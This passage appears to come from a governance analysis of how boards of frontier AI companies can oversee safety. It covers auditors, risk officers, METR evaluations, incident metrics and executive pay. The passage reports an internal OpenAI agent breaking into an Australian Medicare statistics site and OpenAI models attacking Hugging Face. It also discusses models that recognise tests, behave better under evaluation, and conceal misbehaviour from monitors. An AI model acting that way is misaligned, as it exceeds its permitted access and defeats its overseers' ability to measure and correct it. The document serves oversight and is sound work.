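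AI companies have more reason to strengthen internal audit than any other group. Schuett explains in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors report to the board and judge whether the company's whole system for managing risk works. They could also receive complaints from staff. He accepts that they slow work down, that senior managers can win them over, and that their value depends on their skill at spotting weak safeguards.

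Auditors might catch faults that a company has missed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that it had not noticed earlier. The gap led the company to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Auditors who tested every required filter once a quarter would probably have found the gap within about three months.

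The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed, does not. Companies of that size generally have them anyway, mostly to check accounts and legal compliance, so a safety committee should ask how many of the auditors can understand a model's test logs.

### A risk officer with access to directors

The best evidence for having a risk officer report directly to the board comes from Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks with this arrangement did better in the 2007–2008 crisis. They studied 372 American banks and measured performance by share returns and return on equity. The usual signs of good governance, such as a high proportion of independent directors, mostly made no difference or went with worse results. One plausible reason is that independent directors can't do much with information that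 management has already filtered.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management came through the financial crisis better. Their index of risk management was based partly on the risk officer's standing, including whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

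These findings only weakly support giving a head of safety both rank and access. Cautious banks may have made safer loans anyway. Both studies also relied largely on banks' disclosures, which can't show whether anyone listened to the officer. And they measured losses to the banks and their shareholders, whereas the worst harm from AI could fall on outsiders.

A direct line to the board does little good if the chief executive can dismiss the person using it. The British bank HBOS needed a government rescue in 2008. The next year Paul Moore, its former head of regulatory risk, told Parliament that he had lost his job after warning the board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS replaced him with a sales manager who, Moore said, had never managed risk. The former chief executive denied that Moore lost his job because of the warnings, and an inquiry by KPMG, the bank's own auditor, rejected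 Moore's claims.

A safety committee cannot easily resolve such a dispute afterwards, so the company should need the committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the head of safety or to cut that person's pay. The head of safety should also report to the chief executive, because someone who reports only to directors may stop hearing about everyday decisions. The Federal Reserve requires this dual reporting for chief risk officers at large banks.

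### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

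OpenAI denies this. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that senior specialists now handle separate subjects, so they disagree mainly about whether those specialists still count as a team.

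Specialists who work beside researchers can influence a model while it is still in training, and they may understand it better than a separate office would. Constantin objects that no single team now assesses all of a model's risks together. A model might fall just short of the danger level in both hacking and self-improvement, yet be dangerous because it combines them. Someone has to be responsible for noticing such combinations, and that person is presumably Jain.

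If one vice president runs both research and safety, that person can settle a disagreement between the two before the chief executive or any director hears of it. To prevent this, the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI signed, calls for a senior executive to monitor risk management without also being responsible for research or product development. A vice president over both research and safety could not fill that role, but a sufficiently senior head of safety could. OpenAI's spokesperson did not say whether Jain can go directly to the safety committee. Directors could settle the most important part of the dispute by guaranteeing that access in writing.

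### Private sessions

The committee should hold the model charter's private sessions at every regular meeting, and should meet the head of safety, the chief internal auditor and the outside evaluator separately. If someone has to ask for a session, the chief executive can tell from the request that something is wrong.

Directors will learn more from specific questions than from asking whether anyone has concerns. They can ask the head of safety what was cut from earlier drafts of the report, which decision from the past quarter he or she would have made differently, and who in the company would disagree with these answers. The chair should then raise any serious point with the chief executive, if possible without revealing who made it.

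### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can give directors bad news without risking a career at the company. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, did this for Anthropic in 2026, although it wrote for the public as much as for the board.

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. They cover how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, because very fast progress could outrun its safeguards. In the public version in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from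 one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast. Five days later, in an amendment to its S-1 filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

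The public wording in August was defensible, but it left out the most important doubt. A director who read only that version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own staff did. METR had raised a related problem months earlier in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which criticised the February report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A committee that kept a list of such criticisms could have asked in August how the new report dealt with this one.

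An evaluator's findings also depend on the terms of its access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's later study of research speed went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for data.

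Management could also redact the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. That may be a good reason to withhold evidence from the public, but it doesn't apply to directors, who must keep the company's secrets. The safety committee should receive the full report on the same day as the executives.

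The committee should also choose the evaluator and agree on the questions. The White House accord partly meets this standard, since the auditors that companies must engage by the end of December will report to a board committee. Anthropic's trust has the power to request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

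### Confidential reports from staff

Employees need another way to report safety concerns when the people who normally receive them are part of the problem. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, staff could anonymously report breaches to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the framework. Complaints about that officer could go to directors. Sam McCandlish, who holds the post, is one of the company's seven founders, so an employee who thought the founders were taking too much risk might hesitate to tell him.

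American aviation offers a better model. Pilots distrusted a system that had them report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional mistakes that pilots report promptly. An AI company could similarly have a law firm or an independent ombudsperson collect reports, remove the names, and send every serious report, otherwise unedited, to the chair of the safety committee.

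Staff will judge such a scheme partly by what happens to colleagues who speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the safety committee could find out. Whistleblower laws provide only minimum protection, so a company should also have to let its committee hear both sides before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The company could still dismiss employees who had seriously broken the rules, and other staff would have some reason to trust the scheme.

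### The Medicare portal breach

Even a warning that gets through every step can arrive too late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

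| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

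The delay had two main causes, which need different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and found it only by searching back through billions of agent runs. Better monitoring might have shortened that period, but a rule about informing directors could not have. OpenAI's security team then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before the Australian government did. A rule requiring the team to report such discoveries to the safety committee the same day could have prevented most of this second delay, because a director would naturally ask whether anyone had told the victim.

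The date OpenAI's directors learned of the breach does not appear to be public. The safety committee should have been easy to reach, since the company announced in August that the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The directors share responsibility for the silence if they knew in August, but if they first heard in September, the company failed to report to them properly. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the date.

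Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian lawmakers on 6 October. He acknowledged that the company should have alerted the government sooner and promised that it would report incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Ten days later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two newly disclosed incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" and had also taken months to discover or reveal.

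### A one-page quarterly report

Most safety information can wait for a regular meeting, but some cannot. The table below is a quarterly report for an imaginary frontier AI company. Its last column lists the events that should prompt a phone call to the committee's chair within four hours.

| Entry | This quarter | Last quarter | Call within four hours if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models acting outside their permitted environment | 2, one of which reached another organisation's server | 0 | A model touches any outside system, or staff can't confirm that they have stopped it |
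| Longest time before staff discovered such an event | 41 days | None | Staff discover an old event that would have required a call |
| Required safeguards found not working | 1, for 9 days | 1, for 2 hours | The safeguard protects against a catastrophic risk |
| Models at or near a danger threshold | 1, where testers disagree | 0 | A test reaches the threshold, or qualified staff disagree about whether it has |
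| Overdue safety repairs | 7, the oldest by 160 days | 4, the oldest by 70 days | No call |
| Serious warnings that executives chose to accept | 3 | 1 | The head of safety objects to the decision |
| Confidential staff reports | 5, one about an executive | 6 | A report alleges that someone is hiding a danger |
| Disputes with the outside evaluator | 1 | 0 | An executive refuses access or asks for a finding to be changed |
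| Posts filled in the risk function | 18 of 24 | 23 of 24 | The head of safety resigns or is about to lose the post |

The committee should already know about some of this quarter's entries. The chair should have received calls about the outside server and the testers' disagreement, and about the broken safeguard if it guarded against a catastrophe. If a director first reads about any of these in the quarterly report, the company has broken its own rule, and the committee should find out who decided not to call.

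The other entries are more useful when read together. Overdue repairs have risen from four to seven while the risk function has lost five people, who may have been the ones following up on repairs. A director can ask about that without technical knowledge, and can also ask which executives accepted the three warnings.

The four hours should begin when someone reasonably suspects an event, not when an investigation confirms it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity well before the company realised that its models were responsible. If the four hours had started at confirmation, nobody would have had to call a director in the meantime. Any senior member of the safety staff should be able to make the call without permission, and should tell the chief executive at the same time. The committee can then meet within 24 hours if the event is serious.

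Some of these calls will be false alarms, and directors would learn to ignore the calls if there were too many false alarms. But each one takes only a few minutes, so the company should start with broad triggers and narrow them if the chair receives more than two or three false alarms a month.

The head of safety should write and sign the board's safety report. The chief executive may add comments but not change the figures. Each quarter, internal auditors should pick a few entries without notice and check them against the original records.

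### Whether directors can understand it

Executives may object that part-time directors cannot understand how a frontier AI model behaves, however good their information is. METR's study lends some support to this objection. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. A director with one afternoon to read the papers won't settle a question that specialists disagree about after months of access.

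Directors seldom have to settle technical disagreements themselves. They need to know that qualified people disagree, and what the company will do if the more worrying view is right. A former banker can see that an estimate just below two, with a real chance of being higher, does not rule out a factor of two. The same person could have asked why NASA's engineers and managers differed a thousandfold in their estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Audit committee members already work this way when they question the accountants without recalculating the accounts.

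This only works for doubts that somebody has raised. A director without technical knowledge would probably not have thought to ask whether one of Anthropic's filters had a gap, and the company's own specialists missed it for eleven months. For problems nobody has raised, the committee depends on its technical members, its advisers and the internal auditors.

Simplifying the material can also hide the problem. Many boards receive risk reports in red, amber and green, and a green mark could have stood for either version of Anthropic's August estimate. Each entry should instead give a range and name anyone senior who disagrees with it. Before a vote on a release, the chair can ask each member to explain the main danger in their own words and say what evidence would change their mind. If most can't, the executives have not explained the risk well enough for the committee to accept it, and the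 release should wait until they have.

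## Choosing measures of safety performance

Directors can receive prompt, accurate figures and still learn little about the main danger, because the figures measure something else. This happened at two oil-industry companies, BP and Transocean, shortly before and after explosions that killed a total of 26 people. A committee overseeing AI faces the same problem, since the harms it most wants to prevent are too rare to count.

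### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a company has made 50 releases without a catastrophic failure. If each release had the same chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of 50 clean releases in a row would be (1 − *p*)^50, which is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any catastrophe rate up to about 6% per release. Dividing three by the number of releases gives nearly the same upper limit.

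| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest rate per release compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 748 | 0.4% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the record can't show it. In the example of the $2 billion launch, society broke even at a 0.4% chance of disaster. A company making ten releases a year would need about 75 years without a catastrophe to show that it met that standard. This figure holds only if all releases are equally risky. New AI models can do things that older ones could not, so a clean record with the older ones is weaker evidence about the new ones.

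### Leading and lagging indicators

Boards need to measure things that happen more often than disasters. Lagging indicators measure harm that has happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators measure the safeguards in place before harm occurs, such as the share of safety valves inspected on time.

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also treats the failure of an important safeguard as a lagging indicator, even if nobody was hurt. Often only luck determines whether such a failure ends in a small accident or a catastrophe. The guide recommends listing what could go wrong and the safeguards against it, then choosing one leading and one lagging indicator for each important safeguard.

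For an AI company, one such safeguard is the closed environment in which it tests models. The leading indicator could be the share of these environments that pass a weekly check of whether the internet can be reached from inside. The lagging indicator would be the number of times a model got out. With both indicators, the board can see when the checks are testing the wrong thing, because models get out even though every check passes. It can also see when the company has avoided escapes only by luck, because the checks keep failing.

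### BP's Texas City refinery

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, led by the former secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety concerns the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once.

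BP had reduced its injury rates and took this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. But explosions are so rare that in a normal year they add nothing to the injury rate, however badly a company manages the risk. Other figures from Texas City looked much worse.

| At Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes of material from pipes and equipment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
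| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

Unlike disasters, leaks were common enough to show a trend. The yearly count rose by 208 in two years. If leaks had occurred independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would typically have changed it by about 20. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, although the panel thought that BP's refineries were probably reporting too few incidents.

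BP knew these measures mattered. In mid-2003 a report to the board committee that oversaw safety said the company would monitor leaks and overdue inspections. Yet the committee's report for 2005, dated 16 months after the explosion, still mainly tracked injuries and environmental measures. Managers also combined the refineries' figures as they passed them upwards, so the formal reports to the head of the refining division no longer showed Texas City separately. BP was able to reduce the backlog of inspections at the refinery, and reported only 133 overdue for 2005.

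Baker and colleagues blamed BP's problems partly on its reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, objected that they sometimes confused the distinction between leading and lagging indicators with the one between personal and process safety, since both kinds of safety can have both kinds of indicator. He has a point, because leaks are a lagging indicator and they gave BP at least two years' warning. BP's worse mistake was to measure the wrong hazard. An AI company would make the same mistake if it treated a fall in rude or mistaken chatbot answers as evidence that its models won't break into other companies' systems.

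### Transocean's "best year"

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in April 2010 while working for BP. Nine of the 11 people killed were Transocean employees. *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) recounts that a year later the company told shareholders 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance" by certain statistical measures.

When American regulators asked Transocean to explain its calculations, the company replied that safety determined a quarter of executives' cash bonuses, through two equally weighted measures (Transocean, 2011). A lower result was better on both measures.

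| Measure, per 200,000 hours worked | Target | 2010 result | Payout by formula | Payout after the board committee's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Points for the potential severity of incidents | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Both together | | | 115% | 67.4% |

The injury rate counted a death as one case, just like a cut that needed stitches. The severity measure gave 1 point to an incident that could have required first aid and 30 to one that could have killed somebody. If, for illustration, Transocean's employees worked 40 million hours that year, a rate of 0.74 would represent 148 cases, and the nine deaths would make up 6% of them. The explosion would account for 0.15 of the 35.4 severity points if Transocean scored it as one incident, or 1.35 if it scored each death separately, so small improvements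 elsewhere could easily outweigh the explosion.

The managers responsible for a rig were also the first to score the severity of its incidents, though the company reviewed their scores. Managers in that position have an obvious reason to give low scores.

The board's compensation committee overrode the formula and cancelled the payout for the injury rate because of the deaths, but it kept the payout for severity. The year before, after deaths in four regions, it had cancelled the executives' entire bonus. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) put the chief executive's bonus for 2010 at $374,062, and by the company's formula about $140,000 of that was for safety. After an outcry, senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to the victims' families, according to Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

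A board can avoid this result by reporting catastrophic hazards separately from minor ones and never averaging the two. Keeping them separate matters even more if the board intends to tie executives' pay to the figures.

### Counting incidents

An AI company can define severity levels in advance and count the incidents at each level. OpenAI published some counts in March 2026 from a system that monitors its internal coding agents. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic escaped monitoring.

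Four months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and called this its most severe event of the kind. The March figures could have been correct, because they covered agents doing ordinary coding work, while the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. A director who saw "none at the highest level" needed to ask which models and uses the count left out. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

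Managers can lower an incident count by rating incidents as less severe or defining "incident" more narrowly. Someone outside the team should therefore assign the severity, and auditors should rescore a sample of incidents each quarter using the previous year's definitions.

Boards find it harder to detect when staff are discouraged from reporting incidents. Suppose ten incidents occur and staff report eight. If the company then penalises teams for their incidents and staff report only 40% of them, the reported number can fall to six while the true number rises to 15. Baker and colleagues quoted a warning in an American safety standard that companies judged only on injuries may "manage the numbers" instead of improving safety. Companies should penalise people who hide incidents or fail to fix them, and never those who report them.

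A committee can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two sources. Suppose automatic monitoring finds 30 incidents, staff report 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The monitor caught three quarters of the incidents that staff reported. If it also caught three quarters of the rest, there were about 40 altogether. The two lists contain 35 different incidents, so about five are on neither. This estimate is too low if staff and the monitor tend to miss the same incidents, such as misbehaviour that a model has concealed well.

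*OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that, in such a comparison, OpenAI's monitor found every incident that employees had raised, along with others they had not. According to IT Brief UK, however, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use. Planting known faults gives a more direct check, but a small number of them provides only limited evidence. By the same arithmetic as for the 50 releases, a monitor that catches all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to 14% of similar faults.

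In September 2026 OpenAI also began publishing individual cases of misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a case, and that employees who want a case disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The safety committee should see how many cases staff flagged and how many of those the company chose not to publish, because a small number of published cases could mean either that little went wrong or that managers rejected most reports.

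### Time to detect and repair

The length of an incident includes the time taken to notice it, stop it, and repair its cause. Companies tend to publish figures for the stages they handle well. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful, but somebody must first notice the danger and give the order. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover that an agent had broken into an Australian Medicare website.

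OpenAI's targets for publishing incidents have a similar limitation, because they don't measure how long a case went unnoticed. The company aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, and it allows longer for complex ones. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest event to the previous October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that event.

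The easiest way to make the average incident response time look better is to start the clock late, such as when an investigation confirms the incident. Managers can also average only the closed cases, which leaves out the worst ones for as long as they stay open. A company whose monitor flags a thousand small problems within 30 minutes will have an excellent average even if one serious intrusion lasts two months. The committee should ask for both the average and the longest time, counted from when the event began, and for how long each open case has been open. Auditors can check the reported start times against the original logs and count the faults that came back after being marked as repaired.

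### Tests, exceptions and overdue repairs

Incidents show which safeguards have failed. Three other measures can show that safeguards are weakening before anything goes wrong.

**The share of required tests finished before release** should be 100%, and the board also needs the names of any missing tests. Finishing 49 tests out of 50 is a poor result if the missing one checks whether the model helps with biological weapons. Managers can reach 100% by removing tests from the list, rushing them, or calling a release a "preview". To reveal this, the company should settle the list before testing begins, record every later change, and compare the time spent on each test with the time spent for the previous model. Testing only before release can also be too late, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce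 structured safety documents before they continue training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. A board could count those documents in the same way as tests.

Each exception to safety policy should have a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. A low number of exceptions looks good, but managers can achieve it by ignoring the policy without requesting an exception, or by rewriting the policy so that they no longer need one. The committee should therefore see every policy change alongside the number of exceptions, and auditors should check a few projects for unrecorded departures from the policy. Repeated renewals are another warning sign, because an exception that keeps being renewed has in effect changed the policy.

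**Overdue audit findings.** Managers can reduce this number by moving deadlines or by closing a finding when they have written a plan but repaired nothing. Moving a deadline has no effect if delays are counted from the original date, and retesting a sample of closed findings can reveal problems that were never repaired. Auditors should also count findings that recur. Baker and colleagues found repeated audit findings at BP's refineries, which suggested that BP had not corrected the underlying causes. A company can also have few overdue findings because it does few audits, so the committee needs to know how many audits took place.

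### Independent tests and models that recognise them

The results of outside tests are harder for managers to influence. On joining OpenAI's safety committee, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). But a company can choose a lenient evaluator, allow only a few days for testing, provide a version of the model with stronger safeguards than customers will get, or commission several tests and report only the best result. A board's safety committee should receive a list of every test the company commissioned, including unfinished ones, with the model version, the days of access and the number of attempts. Each evaluator should confirm its own entry.

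Unlike an oil refinery, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use, even if no one at the company intends this. AI Productivity reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, judged that it was being tested 10% of the time in OpenAI's standard tests, compared with 4% for its successor, GPT-5.1. GPT-5's rate was substantially lower in tests built from real use.

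Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, the measured rate will be 1.8%, which is close to the true rate. If a later model misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.2%, and the company will appear to have made its model nine times safer. A falling failure rate is therefore evidence of improvement only if the recognition rate has not risen. The average recognition rate can also mislead, because a model might recognise tests of its most dangerous abilities much more often than other tests.

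The best check on safety tests is to compare their results with what happens in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. OpenAI also has AI models search past conversations in which a user's mood worsened, to find failures that no test was designed to detect. If failures are much more common in real use than in comparable tests, the committee should stop relying on those tests until the company can explain the difference. Similar failure rates are less conclusive, because a model that conceals its behaviour well might do so in both settings.

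### Reading a scorecard

The scorecard below is for an imaginary frontier AI company. It pairs each measure with a second figure that would help show whether someone had gamed the measure.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 6 | 3 | Staff reported 4 of the 6, but none of the 3 |
| Longest time from the start of an incident to its repair | 34 days | 9 days | Monitoring caught 12 of 20 planted faults, then 18 of 20 |
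| Required tests finished before release | 46 of 50 | 40 of 40 | Managers removed 10 tests from the list |
| Exceptions to safety policy | 5 | 2 | The policy did not change, and auditors found no unrecorded exceptions |
| Overdue audit findings | 9 | 4 | Managers extended 7 deadlines that had already passed |
| Attacks that beat the safeguards in an independent test | 8 of 200 | 3 of 200 | The evaluator had 10 days, then 4 |

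All six measures improved, and a chief executive could truthfully call this the company's best quarter for safety, but the checks support only two of the improvements. The shorter repair time is believable because monitoring seems to have got better, and the fall in exceptions looks genuine.

The testing result is probably worse than last quarter's. If the ten missing tests were still necessary, the company finished 40 out of 50, or 80%, down from 92%. The head of safety should explain each removal in writing, and the committee should restore any test without a good explanation. Overdue findings also rose, from nine to 11, when counted from the original deadlines.

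The committee can learn very little from the independent test. The evaluator had less than half as much time, and even with equal time, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in five. The committee should pay for another ten-day test before it draws any conclusion.

Luck could also explain the fall in incidents. If each of the nine incidents were equally likely to occur in either quarter, they would split six to three or more unevenly about half the time. Staff reported none of this quarter's three incidents, and that needs attention. It might also be chance, since three is a small number, but the chair should ask about it in private sessions with the head of safety and some of the engineers. If a manager has started to count incidents against teams, the committee should end the practice at once and disregard the incident count until staff are reporting again.

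## Tying executives' pay to safety

Once a board has safety measures it trusts, it can make executives' pay depend on them. Transocean's directors tied a quarter of the annual bonus to safety, but executives still earned money for safety in the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Better measures would have prevented that payout. A board also has to decide how much pay should depend on safety, and at most companies the amount is tiny compared with what executives gain when the share price rises.

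### How companies build executive pay

The chief executive of a large American company usually receives a salary, an annual bonus and shares. A group of directors called the compensation committee sets or recommends the terms. The bonus has a target amount, and the executive gets more or less depending on the year's results. The company promises the shares in advance, and they "vest", or become the executive's to keep, after several years if the executive has stayed and, often, if the company has met certain goals.

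Shares are normally the largest part of an executive's pay. According to Microsoft, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a salary of $2.5 million, a target bonus of $7.5 million and a target share award of $50 million in the year to June 2025. Shares made up 83% of that total.

A board can tie any of these parts of pay to safety, except the salary. The table shows what each method could cost an imaginary chief executive with a target bonus of $3 million and $50 million in unvested shares.

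| Method | How it works | Most the executive could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted target | Safety decides a fixed part of the bonus, here 10% | $0.3 million |
| Multiplier | The board multiplies the whole bonus by a safety score, here between 0.5 and 1.2 | $1.5 million |
| Minimum standard | The company pays no bonus if safety falls below a set level | $3 million |
| Deferral | The executive waits several years for the money | Nothing directly, but the board can still cancel it |
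| Malus | The board cancels pay it has awarded but not yet handed over | $50 million, plus any deferred bonus |
| Clawback | The board recovers pay the executive has already received | Whatever the contract covers |

With a weighted target, good financial results can make up for bad safety. If safety counts for 10% of the bonus, an executive who scores zero on safety and 120% on everything else still collects 108% of the target. A multiplier makes this harder, and a minimum standard makes it impossible. But a minimum standard gives an executive just below the line a $3 million incentive to dispute the figures, and one well above it gains nothing by improving.

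Clawback is the hardest method to use, because the executive may have spent the money and will have paid tax on it. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, also limits employers' ability to take back wages they have paid. A board there should rely mainly on deferral and malus.

American stock exchanges require listed companies to have a clawback policy, but it only has to cover accounting errors, not safety failures. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonus that resulted from the wrong figures over the previous three years. Microsoft's policy also lets the board recover pay from an executive who committed, knew of or was wilfully blind to a significant legal or compliance violation. It still doesn't cover an executive who released a dangerous product without breaking any law or company rule.

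### What a launch is worth to the chief executive

Suppose the same chief executive is considering a launch that would raise the share price by 5%, adding $2.5 million to the value of their $50 million in shares. If the launch also made the company miss its safety target, their bonus would fall by $0.3 million, but they would still be $2.2 million better off.

Now suppose that after a serious failure the board can cancel half the shares, and that this half was worth $25 million before the launch. If the launch has a 10% chance of causing such a failure, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which equals the gain. The same calculation gives the break-even point for other penalties.

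| What the executive loses after a serious failure | Chance of failure at which the launch stops paying |
|---|---|
| $0.3 million, the safety part of the bonus | None, because the launch pays even if failure is certain |
| $3 million, the whole bonus | 83% |
| $25 million, half the shares | 10% |
| $50 million, all the shares | 5% |
| $625 million | 0.4% |

The last row uses the 0.4% chance of disaster at which the $2 billion launch stopped being worthwhile for society. To make this chief executive refuse a launch at that risk, the board would have to threaten a loss of more than twelve times the $50 million in shares. No realistic pay scheme can do that, so a board cannot rely on pay to prevent rare catastrophes and needs the power to refuse the launch itself.

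The table leaves out several things that would make a real executive more careful. The share price would fall after a failure, most people would hate to lose half their wealth, and a chief executive may also care about the victims or fear prison. Delays in discovering failures would make an executive less careful. If half of all serious failures came to light only after the executive had sold the shares, the 10% in the table would become 20%.

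The same amount of pay can deter executives much more if the board penalises unsafe conduct instead of waiting for a disaster. Suppose executives can meet the launch date only by skipping a required test, and internal auditors would catch this four times out of five. A penalty of just over $3.1 million would then be enough to outweigh the $2.5 million gain. That is close to one year's bonus, so even an ordinary pay package is large enough to discourage executives from breaking safety rules that auditors check.

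### Microsoft's security score

Microsoft began linking senior leaders' pay to security after two serious hacks. In 2023, hackers tied to China read the emails of senior American officials, and a government review blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft. Then a Russian state-backed group stole information that it used to reach the company's source code and internal systems, as Quartz recounts. In 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella asked the directors to reduce his bonus to reflect his responsibility for security. They gave him a bonus of $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million.

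His total reported pay still rose that year, from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, mainly because the accounting value of his share awards had increased with the share price. Someone who saw only the total would not have known that the directors had penalised him.

For the following year, the board added security to the bonus formula, with a weight of 10% for Nadella. At target, this was worth $0.75 million, or 1.25% of his target pay. The directors' earlier one-off cut of about $5.5 million was seven times as large, so their discretion had a much stronger effect than the new formula. They can still use it to reduce a payment.

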